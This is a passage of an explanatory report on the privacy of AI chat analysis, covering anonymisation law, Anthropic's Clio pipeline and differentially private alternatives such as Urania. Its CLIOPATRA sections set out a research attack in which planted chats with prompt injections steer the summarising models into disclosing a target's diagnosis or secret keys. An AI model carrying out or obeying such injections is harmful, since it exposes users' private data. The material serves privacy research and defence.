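Like a true aggregate, a successfully anonymised chat falls outside the GDPR and so outside purpose limitation. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party, adopted a draft of new guidance on when data qualify. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are safely anonymous if they meet three criteria:

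- **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can connect a record to another dataset about the same person.
- **No inference.** Nobody can deduce something specific and meaningful about a person from the data, beyond what is true of people in general.

The physics teacher's chat fails all three tests. It is probably the only chat with that combination of details. A reader could find her name on a school website and then infer that she has had a transplant.

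Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, so the organisation must then ask whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The answer can differ between recipients. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. The board interprets this strictly. A method counts as successful if it identifies a single person in a large dataset with enough confidence. A company should not rely on a recipient's lack of motivation, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident. A ban in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection. The board also expects AI agents to lower the time and cost of re-identification, and it tells companies not to describe data as "de-identified" if people in the data can still be identified.

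The UK regulator's test is more practical. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is under review after the 2025 reform, the risk of identification must be "sufficiently remote". To judge this, an organisation imagines a "motivated intruder", whom the law firm Boyes Turner describes as reasonably competent, with access to resources such as the internet and willing to make enquiries among people who know the individual. The test suits chats well because it assumes the motive and concerns only the means. A few years ago, a reasonably competent person could have identified the author of an occasional chat with some effort. Li's experiment indicates that such a person can now do it for the price of a cup of coffee or less.

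Regulators have been more flexible when they control who receives the data. EU law requires Google to share search data, much like the data AOL published in 2006, with rival search engines. The European Data Protection Board commented on the European Commission's plans for this sharing in May 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board called the click data highly unique but accepted anonymisation backed by contracts. In the annex to the covering letter, Talus (2026), the board's chair, stressed that the measures might not be sufficient in other cases.

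### What this means for 20 million chats

The New York court that ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chats relied on a similar mix of redaction and restricted access. American judges don't apply the European criteria, but the factual question of whether chats can be traced to the people who wrote them is the same.

None of the measured success rates apply directly to the 20 million chats. An interview about someone's career is full of clues to their identity, while many chats are requests for a recipe or a better subject line. In the collection of ordinary chats that Pham and colleagues used, the median chat contained only 45 words from the user. Most of the 20 million chats are probably safe even from a determined attacker, but tracing just one in 10,000 would reveal who wrote 2,000 of them.

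Cost would not be much of an obstacle for a well-funded attacker. At Li's price, trying every chat would cost up to $10 million, and a cheap first pass to discard chats such as recipe requests would reduce that considerably. Someone interested in a particular person could instead search the chats for her job, town and hobbies. In the LinkedIn experiment, this kind of search held up fairly well as the pool grew. At 90% precision, it found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. The small sample offers some protection, because most users will have few or no chats in it, so an attacker would rarely have a long history for any one person.

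The protective order therefore protects the people in the sample more than removing their names does, because the lawyers and experts who see the chats would risk penalties and their careers by tracing someone. A court order is also closer to a legal prohibition than to a contract, and the European board generally assumes that people obey the law. But the order would not restrain a hacker who steals the files, and it doesn't prevent people from being identified by accident. Nobody can read 20 million chats by hand, so the parties will presumably use software, and Wen and Li cite research in which models identified people during ordinary analysis without being asked for a name.

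According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, held in December 2025 that OpenAI had failed to show how its users' privacy was at risk, given both safeguards. OpenAI (2025) objected, citing Paul Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), a law review article on the failure of anonymisation. Better evidence appeared only after the district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Li's paper came out a few days later, and the study by Lermen and colleagues followed in February. Both were public when the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats in March.

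## How private are AI-written summaries of many chats?

A provider can study how people use its assistant without giving anyone their chats, by having a language model read the chats and publishing only descriptions of large groups of them. Researchers value these descriptions because they can reveal uses that nobody thought to count in advance. But a written description can state someone's secret outright, while a total can expose a person only through reasoning such as subtracting one total from another.

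### Anthropic's Clio, step by step

Anthropic has documented its system, Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, more fully than its competitors have documented theirs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works and includes its main prompts. The chat in which the physics teacher told an assistant about her mock exam results, her robotics club and her kidney transplant could be one of a million that Anthropic analyses.

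A small model reads each chat and writes an answer of at most two sentences to a question about it, such as what the user is asking for. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all proper nouns. For the teacher's chat, it might write, "The user asked for advice on tiredness after a kidney transplant." Other software converts every answer into a list of 768 numbers and uses the lists to group answers with similar meanings. The answer about her chat would probably join others about recovering from surgery.

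The system then discards any group with too few chats or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads 50 random answers from the group, and 50 from just outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Anthropic tells this model, too, to omit private information. Finally, a model rates the privacy of each description from 1 (it could identify an individual) to 5 (general information only), and the system removes those rated 1 or 2. Analysts see the titles, the descriptions and the size of each group.

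Anthropic also tells the models not to hesitate to describe harmful or sensitive subjects, because it wants descriptions specific enough to reveal misuse. The models therefore have to describe subjects specifically while staying vague about people, which is difficult when a chat is about a rare illness and that illness is the best clue to who wrote it.

### What the 2024 tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be hard to give a formal privacy guarantee for free text, so they combined several imperfect safeguards and tested the result. On a sample of 5,000 chats, the privacy checker rated about 10% of the raw chats and about 1.5% of the short answers as containing private information (a rating of 1 or 2). It rated almost all the group descriptions 5 and none 3 or below.

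This is a large improvement, but the evidence for it comes from few descriptions. If groups averaged 100 chats, the size the team assumed when it estimated costs, 5,000 chats would produce about 50 descriptions. Finding no problems in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. A run on a million chats produces thousands of descriptions, so a rate near that limit would mean hundreds of failures.

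The result also depends on the checker, which the team used both as a safeguard and to measure how well the safeguards worked. The checker classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. But the team had made the unsafe examples by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. The test therefore mostly showed that the checker detects explicit identifiers, and much less about whether it would detect several ordinary details that together point to one person.

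Anthropic's main argument is that a leak would have to get past every safeguard. Suppose three safeguards each miss a problem 2% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.02³ of the time, or 8 times in a million. But if whatever gets past one also gets past the others, the rate stays at 2%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that failures might be correlated in this way.

### The version that leads back to accounts

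Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that when Clio is used for research, employees have no access to raw chats and the analysis is never about a specific person. Its last paragraph adds that Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to improve its safety systems, and that staff can link those results to individual accounts.

The safety version drops the minimum group size and the privacy checker, according to Tamkin and colleagues. A small number of authorised staff can see its results, and designated reviewers may read chats flagged for breaking the rules. Anthropic used this version to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used a model to pick out chats that related even loosely to American politics or voting, then ran the system on them. Anthropic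 also runs the safety version on some API traffic, but not on accounts with a zero data retention agreement.

The promise to report only aggregates covers the research version of the tool but not the safety version, and the same chat may pass through both. Few users would object to using the safety version to find spammers, but it may be meant to find exactly the kind of single-member group that the research version discards. When a research study finds violations of Anthropic's rules, the company's standard practice is to pass the aggregated findings to its safety team, which could then look for the accounts behind them.

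### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google do

The other large providers have published studies based on similar systems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of about 1.1 million conversations. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. All four providers begin by removing names and similar details, or by telling a model to leave them out.

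| System | What a model makes of each chat | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | A short free-text answer, or a choice from fixed answers | Undisclosed number of chats and accounts |
| OpenAI's study | Labels from fixed lists | 100 users, for results by job and education |
| Microsoft's health study | A short free-text summary, then labels | None given in its privacy section |
| Google's ATLAS | A short free-text summary | 10 users |

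OpenAI's design leaves the least room for a leak through written text. Five classifiers, models that sort text into categories, label each message from lists written in advance, so the result is a table of counts with no sentence that could contain a diagnosis. The 100-user rule comes from United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which describes a secure environment where researchers could run only pre-approved queries. OpenAI also left out deleted chats and anyone who had opted out of training, so the training setting also covered this study. Because the labels were fixed, the researchers could find only what they had thought to list.

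Microsoft describes its method as "eyes-off", meaning that no researcher sees a raw chat. The results are broad enough to be low-risk in themselves. For example, the fifth most common topic in the largest category, general health information, accounts for roughly 13,000 chats. But *It's About Time* (Microsoft, 2025) goes too far in claiming that extracting only a summary "maintains full privacy". A summary of one person's chat is still a record about that person, even if it avoids the user's own words, as in the health study.

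Google uses by far the smallest published threshold, but its filters remove more beforehand, including health information as well as contact details. Its researchers then match the resulting groups to official lists of occupations and household activities. In *Understanding the AI economy*, Iscenko and Strand (2026) claim "the highest level of privacy protections" for the project. The four protections that Iscenko and colleagues list do not include differential privacy, although Google researchers had presented a system built on it in 2025, which Google Research describes in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*.

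### When summaries quote their sources

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested the simplest way for a group summary to leak. Mehta, who works at Adobe, generated 3,000 artificial chats on 24 topics and planted canaries in many of them. Canaries are unique strings that show data has leaked if they appear in a summary, and Mehta's included made-up email addresses and phone numbers. Software sorted the chats into 54 groups and described each group by quoting typical examples.

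Of the 52 groups of chats that contained canaries (strings planted to test for leaks), 50 had at least one in their description. This is almost inevitable when a summary copies sentences from chats full of canaries. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries appeared anywhere, about one for each group that leaked.

Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 chats and ran software that removed text resembling an email address, phone number or other identifier. No canaries leaked, but these protections cut the number of published groups by about two-fifths, from 54 to 32.

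The software probably prevented most of the leaks. The 32 remaining groups still contained 1,699 planted strings. Only two of the original 52 groups had not leaked, so if the grouping stayed the same, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked without the software. A minimum group size can't help when a description quotes one member, however many others there are. The software's task was also easy, because Mehta had given it patterns that matched the planted strings. It would not have caught a phrase like "the only female firefighter in the village".

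Mehta didn't test any provider's system, and Anthropic and Microsoft both tell their models to summarise in general terms. *CanaryBench* shows why those instructions matter, but it can't show how well models follow them, particularly when someone is trying to make them fail.

### An attack with planted chats

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied that situation. Kairouz works at Google, which runs a competing assistant, but the paper was accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and readers can inspect its method.

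Suppose a man wants to know why his 47-year-old colleague is short of breath, and suspects she has asked Claude about it. He knows her age, her sex and that one symptom. Annamalai and colleagues also assume that he knows which models the system uses, the minimum group size and the possible illnesses, and that he can read the published descriptions.

An attacker opens several accounts and types in chats about a patient like the one he is looking for. The system is likely to group these with her real chat because they resemble it. If the minimum group size is 50, he plants 49. The system then discards the group unless her chat joins it, so if the group is kept, he has a signal that she is there, even though the minimum was meant to hide her.

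His chats also contain prompt injections, text that a language model is given as data but follows as an instruction. Some of these instructions are meant to survive the first model's rewriting, and others tell the model that describes the group to include the patient's diagnosis. His own chats don't contain a diagnosis, so any that appears in the description should be hers. He uses the same planted text against several safeguards at once, which is the correlated failure that Tamkin and colleagues had worried about.

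### What the attack achieved

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, built from the published prompts, rather than the live system. They filled it with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. They then added 100 invented patients, one at a time, and tried to work out each one's illness from a list of 47. The team ran the copy with models from four families. The Claude version used Haiku 3 to read the chats, as Anthropic originally did, and Sonnet 4.5 to describe the groups, because Anthropic's original model for that step was no longer available.

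For comparison, Sonnet 4.5 guessed the illness correctly for 22% of patients from age, sex and one symptom, without seeing any of the system's output. The attacker in the table has the same three facts. In a "text search", he looks for matching words in the published descriptions, and in a "model search", a language model reads them for him. If either search finds nothing, he uses the blind guess. In the cautious version, he uses the text search and answers only if he finds a match.

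| Models in the copy | Text search: correct | Model search: correct | Cautious version: gave an answer | Cautious version: correct when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3 | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports success "in up to 65% of cases" with nearly 100% precision. That appears to describe the cautious version of the attack against Qwen, a model for which Anthropic never designed its prompts. Against Claude, the cautious version succeeded for only 17% of patients because it abstained on the other 83%. It was right about all 17 patients for whom it gave an answer, but with so few cases its true accuracy could be as low as about 84%. This is still more worrying than the 39% success rate, which leaves an attacker unsure whether to believe any particular answer,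 because the cautious version answers only when it is likely to be right.

Part of the problem arises before the attacker's instructions take effect. Haiku 3's short answers included the patient's illness in 49% of cases and the patient's sex in 53%. Anthropic's prompt forbids personal information but gives only examples like names and phone numbers, so a model could reasonably keep an illness when the whole chat was about it.

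The attack weakens as the number of chats grows, because the planted chats are less likely to end up beside the target's. To measure this, the researchers gave the attacker five symptoms instead of one and used the cautious version. Against Claude, it extracted the illness from 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. It was right every time at the largest size, compared with 53% for a blind guess. The 2% is two of a hundred invented patients, too few for a precise rate, but the trend is clear. If it continued, a study of 250,000 chats would expose perhaps one patient in a hundred.

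### Why the checker missed every leak

The researchers left Anthropic's privacy checker out of these tests and examined it separately. They collected 163 descriptions, across all four model families, from which the cautious attack had extracted the right illness in tests with 1,000 chats and five known symptoms. The checker flagged none of them. Replacing it with Sonnet 4.5 made no difference, and more than half of the descriptions received the highest privacy rating. The attack was not disguised in these cases.

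This doesn't contradict the 98% accuracy from 2024. The scale is based on how many people a description could fit, and even a rating of 3 allows details that narrow it to a few thousand. "A woman of 47 with breathing problems and lung cancer" fits a great many people. Anthropic's prompt for the checker includes an example about a user's severe suicidal thoughts that deserves a 5, since nothing in it identifies the user. So the checker probably worked as Anthropic designed it, but it could not account for what the attacker already knew, or for the 49 chats he had planted to make sure the description was about her.

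Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic claimed to preserve privacy in a much broader sense than Clio's rules, under which a diagnosis without a name arguably isn't private information. They also tested secret access keys, which are clearly specific information. They planted chats to extract the keys from 100 artificial coding requests and obtained 56 keys from the Claude version. The requests asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which made a leak more likely.

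The researchers also tried to disguise the result as an ordinary research topic that mentioned the illness only in passing. With Claude, at 1,000 chats and five known symptoms, the disguised version still gave an answer for 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the undisguised one. Age, sex or symptoms appeared in about 15% of the disguised descriptions and in all of the undisguised ones. A human reviewer might well miss a disguised description, though the researchers did not test this.

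The researchers believe that OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's systems are vulnerable in principle, but have not attacked them. OpenAI's system uses fixed labels, so instructions to reveal a diagnosis could not make it appear in the output. An attacker could still use planted chats to push a rare label past the 100-user limit, much as Korolova proposed doing with fake accounts on Facebook. The researchers did attack a system with differential privacy, which resisted much better than Anthropic's checker but lost useful detail.

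### The August 2026 release

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. By their account, the company acknowledged the overall risk, commented on whether the attack was realistic, and listed changes it was considering, including better filtering and tighter access to the system.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had let outsiders use the system's results for their own research. Teams at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford team found, for instance, that over half the conversations involved consequential tasks, such as work that affects other people. None of the researchers ran the system or saw a chat. They received descriptions of groups of chats, along with totals, which Anthropic also published.

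Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the precautions. Lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the researchers' questions, and the researchers first tested them on WildChat. Anthropic's staff then read every group description before sharing it. The company excluded business and API customers, and its study of its coding tool included only people who had allowed it to train on their data.

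Anthropic also commissioned the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify someone from the published descriptions, giving it two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. The lab identified nobody, but it linked one group of users to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept phrases unique to that tool. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation because the link identified no person or organisation, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and run the lab's linking method on future releases.

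The audit is good evidence about the data that Anthropic released. A capable team with an incentive to find something searched real outputs, which Annamalai and colleagues never had. But the team worked on finished descriptions and could not have planted chats before the study ran, so the audit did not test a release that an attacker had prepared in advance.

Anthropic's threat model, which sets out the attacks the system must withstand, is demanding in some respects. It uses the European regulators' three criteria for anonymity and the ICO's motivated intruder test, and assumes that the intruder knows the method and has the best available AI models. It treats working out that a particular person has a serious medical condition as a harm. It also treats narrowing a chat to twenty possible people as more serious if the chat is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming. It treats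 recovering a suppressed count as a harm only if that exposes someone.

### Is planting chats practical?

Anthropic considered an attack using planted chats and judged it "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight group and get past both the checker and the staff.

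Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. If a study draws one chat in every thousand, an attacker would need to write about 49,000 chats, spread over many accounts, to get 49 into the sample. Raising the minimum size from 50 to 500 would raise that to about 499,000. An attacker with enough money and automation could manage this, but couldn't get the target's own chat into the sample. If she asked about her illness once, the chance of that chat being sampled is one in a thousand. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did against Claude at 100,000 chats, the overall chance of exposing her would be about one in 50,000. She would be at more risk if she had discussed the illness in dozens of chats, and the attacker could try again with each new study.

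Annamalai and colleagues accept that the attack may need millions of planted chats, but they reply that Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse describes people routinely sending that many. They say an audit should assume an attacker stronger than the most practical one at the time. They also argue that the new programme creates a new kind of attacker, a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance who knows the study's design.

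The last of these points is their best. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants chats and, separately, a malicious researcher who writes the questions, but not one person doing both or two people working together. Such an attacker would know the question, which removes much of the guesswork. Anthropic's trial run on WildChat would not catch the attack, because the planted chats would appear only in the real sample. But sampling would still protect most targets, and Anthropic's staff would still read the description.

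Using a copy of Clio with older models, invented patients and far fewer chats, Annamalai and colleagues showed that its safeguards can fail together without its checker detecting it. Imperial College's team showed that skilled people could not identify anyone from one real release. Nobody has reported planting chats in the live system. Anthropic could do that without risk to any user by creating accounts for invented patients, planting chats around them, and checking whether a diagnosis appears in the next study.

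## Can mathematics guarantee an aggregate-only promise?

The safeguards in Anthropic's system depend on language models following instructions, and an attacker can interfere with these safeguards by planting chats. Differential privacy avoids this weakness. It limits how much any one person's data can influence the published results, and the limit holds no matter what a reader already knows or which chats they have planted. Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced it in 2006, and the Census Bureau applied it to its 2020 figures. It can make an aggregate-only promise very strong, but only for what the provider publishes, and only if the limit is tight and covers everything a person has typed.

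### The definition

Take two versions of a provider's data, D and D′, which differ only in that one of them contains a particular record. Let M be the procedure that turns the data into a published result, using some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including the record may not make any result much more or less likely. Epsilon (ε) sets the largest allowed ratio between a result's probabilities with and without the record. That ratio is about 1.1 at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 at 1, and 22,000 at 10.

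Delta (δ) allows for rare failures that epsilon doesn't cover. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each chat in full with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition with a delta of one in a million. Across two million chats, it would expose about two.

### One count with noise

Suppose a manager knows that 11 of the other 99 employees asked the company's wellbeing assistant about antidepressants, and thinks it equally likely that the newcomer did or didn't. The true total is therefore 11 or 12. Before showing the total, the provider adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are exponentially less likely than small ones:

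probability density of an error x = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

With an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the dashboard shows 13.2, the result is 1.2 away from 12 and 2.2 away from 11, so it is e^(2.2 − 1.2), or 2.7 times, as likely if the newcomer asked. The manager's odds move from 1:1 to 2.7:1, which makes her 73% sure. If the dashboard shows 11.8, she is only 65% sure, and at 11.5 she stays at 50%. She can never be more than 73% sure, because the distances to 11 and 12 never differ by more than one.

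Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, give a formula for other starting points. If an attacker would have been right with probability p without seeing the result, then seeing it can raise that probability to at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

With p at 50% and epsilon at 1, this gives the same 73%. With p at 1% and the same epsilon, it gives 2.7%, so a secret that was unlikely before is still unlikely.

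The noise is the same size whether the true count is 12 or 12 million, so it makes a figure about a small team nearly useless but barely affects a figure about a country.

### Large epsilons and heavy users

At an epsilon of 25, the formula would allow an attacker who began with a one-in-a-billion suspicion to end up 98.6% certain. The noise on the dashboard would be so small that rounding to the nearest whole number would give the wrong total only about four times in a million. The provider could truthfully call the figure differentially private even though the manager could still subtract 11 from 12.

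Epsilons also add up. If the dashboard drew fresh noise each time the page loaded, 100 reloads at an epsilon of 1 would total 100, so the reloading trick that defeats random rounding would work here too. Researchers therefore treat epsilon as a privacy budget. The provider fixes a total in advance and stops answering new questions about the same data once it reaches that total. Showing the same noisy figure again adds nothing to the total, because it gives the manager no new information.

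The same calculation applies to a person with many chats. Suppose the provider treats each chat as a separate record, with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, and a woman has asked about lithium in 20 chats. Removing one of them can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7. Removing all 20 can change it by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million, so as a person she is protected only at an epsilon of 20. A count of lithium chats would be 20 higher because of her, and noise of one or two can't hide that. To protect her at an epsilon of 1, the provider would have to count each person once, or cap each person's chats and increase the noise to match.

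### How Urania works

Anthropic's researchers had thought it difficult to give a formal guarantee for written descriptions of chats. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, showed a way to do it. Their system, built at Google, never lets the model that writes a description see the chats or any summary of them:

1. **Grouping.** As in Anthropic's system, a model summarises each chat and software turns the summary into a list of numbers. A differentially private version of a standard grouping method then chooses the centres of the groups, with enough randomness that no single chat can move a centre much. Each chat joins the nearest centre.
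2. **Checking size.** The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group that seems too small.
3. **Counting keywords.** A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the highest.
4. **Writing.** Another model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

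The last step uses none of the privacy budget, because anything computed only from differentially private results reveals no more than those results do. The total epsilon is the sum of the amounts used for the grouping, the sizes and the keyword counts, plus the amount used to build the keyword list if the system builds it from the chats.

This design handles planted instructions better than Anthropic's. An attacker can write a chat that tells the model to expose a patient's diagnosis, but the model that writes the description never reads that chat. The attacker can add at most five keywords per chat to a noisy count.

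The guarantee limits the chance of a leak, and the strength of that limit depends on the epsilon. Google Research's claim that the guarantee "makes it impossible for the LLM to reveal sensitive data" is therefore too strong.

### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared it with Simple-Clio, their simplified copy of Anthropic's system. The table shows how many of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found. The total epsilons include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list. The last column applies Swanberg and colleagues' formula to an attacker who starts at 50%.

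| Setting, as the team labelled it | Total epsilon | Topics found | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | Over 99.99% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | Over 99.99% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 99.97% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 99.3% |

Even Urania's "high privacy" setting guarantees little in the worst case, and it lost more than nine-tenths of the topics. With the noise switched off, Urania found 91% of them, so the noise caused most of the loss. The private grouping method was a large part of the problem. As the privacy budget shrank, it produced about 300 groups instead of 3,700 and placed some group centres where there were no chats.

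The descriptions also became vague. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The word "Russian" may not have been on the list of keywords.

A language model judge still preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. Google Research presented this as a surprising result in Urania's favour. But when the judge scored each summary separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so it was choosing between two poor summaries. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice the loss of detail more.

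The team also tested privacy directly. They made up sets of 100 chats, included one sensitive health chat in half of the sets, and tried to tell from the summaries which sets had it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.53 against Urania, at an epsilon of 21, and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. Google Research called this evidence of "significantly stronger" protection. I think it is safer to conclude that the method was too weak to threaten either system.

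In October 2026, much of the same team proposed *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the grouping step and drops the lists of numbers. A model proposes topics from a noisy count of keywords, sorts the chats into those topics, and repeats the process within each one. When the privacy budget is small, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader, but they still make sense. On public datasets, CALLIOPE's topic descriptions matched their contents much better than Urania's did. It cost about $175 to run on the largest dataset, compared with $40 for Urania.

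### Cliopatra's test of Urania

Annamalai and colleagues had used planted chats to extract diagnoses from a copy of Anthropic's system, and they tried the same attack on Urania. One of them, Peter Kairouz, had also worked on Urania. They tested a simplified version that favoured the attacker because it published groups of any size and its keyword list included every possible illness. The table shows how often the attacker was correct when it gave a diagnosis.

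| Models in the system | Anthropic's design | Urania, epsilon 50 | Urania, epsilon 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| LLaMA 3 | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 71% | 15% |

Illnesses still appeared in the descriptions, but the noise made the attacker unsure whether they were real, because the system sometimes published one that nobody in the group had mentioned. Suppose the keyword counts received half of an epsilon of 25, and each chat could add five keywords. The noise on each count would typically be well under one, but with 47 possible illnesses, the chance that at least one of the 46 wrong ones gained a full point from noise would be about 85%. That would be enough to rival the patient's own illness. At an epsilon of 50, the chance would be about 14%.

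These results don't show that Urania is safe at an epsilon of 25. An attacker who is right half the time has still learned something if blind guessing would be right only a quarter of the time, and Annamalai and colleagues don't report the success rate of blind guessing in this test. They chose large epsilons for comparison and consider them inadequate for real use.

### Why attacks fall short of the limit

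An epsilon of 25 allows an attacker to be nearly certain of a secret, yet the attack on the Claude version was wrong more than half the time. The formal limit covers the worst case, in which the attacker knows every other record and the published result depends on the secret as directly as the definition allows. A real attacker usually knows much less, and much of the secret may be lost before the result is published. In the Claude version, for example, the short summary of the patient's chat left out the illness about half the time.

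*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) gives a mathematical explanation for the gap between the worst-case guarantee and practical attacks. With an epsilon of 7.5, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether someone's data was included could reach 99.9% in the worst case. But for one standard method and certain populations, an attacker without exact knowledge of the rest of the data could not do much better than 52.5%.

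There are two reasons not to rely on this gap. Swanberg and colleagues point out that a better attack may succeed where known ones fail, whereas the formal limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented. An attacker can also get closer to the worst case by planting chats. If a group contains 49 of his chats and one from his target, he knows every record except the one he wants.

### Google's study at an epsilon of 0.04

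In November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues at Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...*, which applied Urania to 2.1 million real Gemini conversations in which people had made or edited images. They report a total epsilon of at most 0.04 and a delta of zero. An attacker who was 50% sure that a given record was in the data could become at most 51% sure, which is about as strong as such a guarantee gets in practice.

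The system still found about 800 groups, with titles as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", but the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people in different categories worded their requests.

Random sampling probably explains much of how Google got usable results with a tiny epsilon. A conversation that isn't in the sample can't affect the results, so sampling reduces epsilon. If Google drew one conversation in a hundred, noise set for an epsilon of about 1.6 would bring the overall epsilon down to 0.04. People had made more than 50 billion images with the tool by May 2026, so the sample was probably a small part of the total. But the study's section on privacy accounting doesn't give the sampling rate.

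The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so the possible privacy loss grows with use. Someone with 20 such conversations has an epsilon of up to 0.8, which could let a 50% suspicion rise to 69%. With 100 conversations, epsilon is up to 4 and the limit is 98%. These are worst cases, but people who use an assistant every day are the most exposed.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The provider chooses epsilon, and a larger value gives it more detailed results but exposes its users to more risk. It also chooses whether the guarantee covers a single chat or all of a person's chats, which can matter more than epsilon. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible, and says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*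 (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) is meant to help organisations judge such claims, and describes common mistakes in implementation. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), an analysis of the 2020 US census, rejects the common belief that a single number such as epsilon can summarise the protection, because the limits on what an attacker can learn depend on what they are trying to infer.

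Each study uses up some of the privacy budget. If a provider published a weekly report with an epsilon of 0.1 per person, the total for someone who used the assistant every week would reach 5.2 after a year, which could raise a reader's suspicion about that person from 50% to more than 99%. Starting a new budget each January would not undo what readers had already learned. Cohen and colleagues list continual updating without exhausting the budget as an open problem. A single detailed release without differential privacy can also expose a person, even if the provider carefully protected every other release.

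Rare groups tend to drop out of the results. Under a rule that Liu and colleagues use for choosing keywords, a word has to appear in about 66 chats to have an even chance of selection, given an epsilon of 1, a delta of one in a million and up to five keywords per chat. A word that appears in 30 chats has a chance of roughly one in 3,000. That protects people with a rare illness from exposure, but a study of drug side effects could miss one that affects only them. A minimum group size has the same drawback and gives no comparable guarantee.

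The largest gap is that differential privacy covers only what the provider publishes. Liu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both state that their systems do not address the risks of collecting the chats in one place or having models process them. Urania needs a model to process every chat it analyses. A provider could publish a study with an epsilon of 0.04 and use the same chats to choose ads, train a model or answer a court order without violating the mathematical guarantee. The study would reveal almost nothing about the woman who asked about lithium, but the provider could still read her full chat in its database.

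Readers also can't tell from a published figure whether the provider added the noise. Some systems try to solve both problems by computing noisy statistics inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates running code and its data from the machine's operator.

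## Can hardware prove what happens to a chat?

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that researchers generally have no way to check a cloud AI service's promise not to log certain data. Even the provider may be unable to keep that promise, since an update could add a new log by accident, or an administrator fixing an outage could copy users' requests along with other data.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) partly solves this problem by keeping the data away from the server's administrators. Its hardware can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement of which code is running, which a phone can check before it sends anything.

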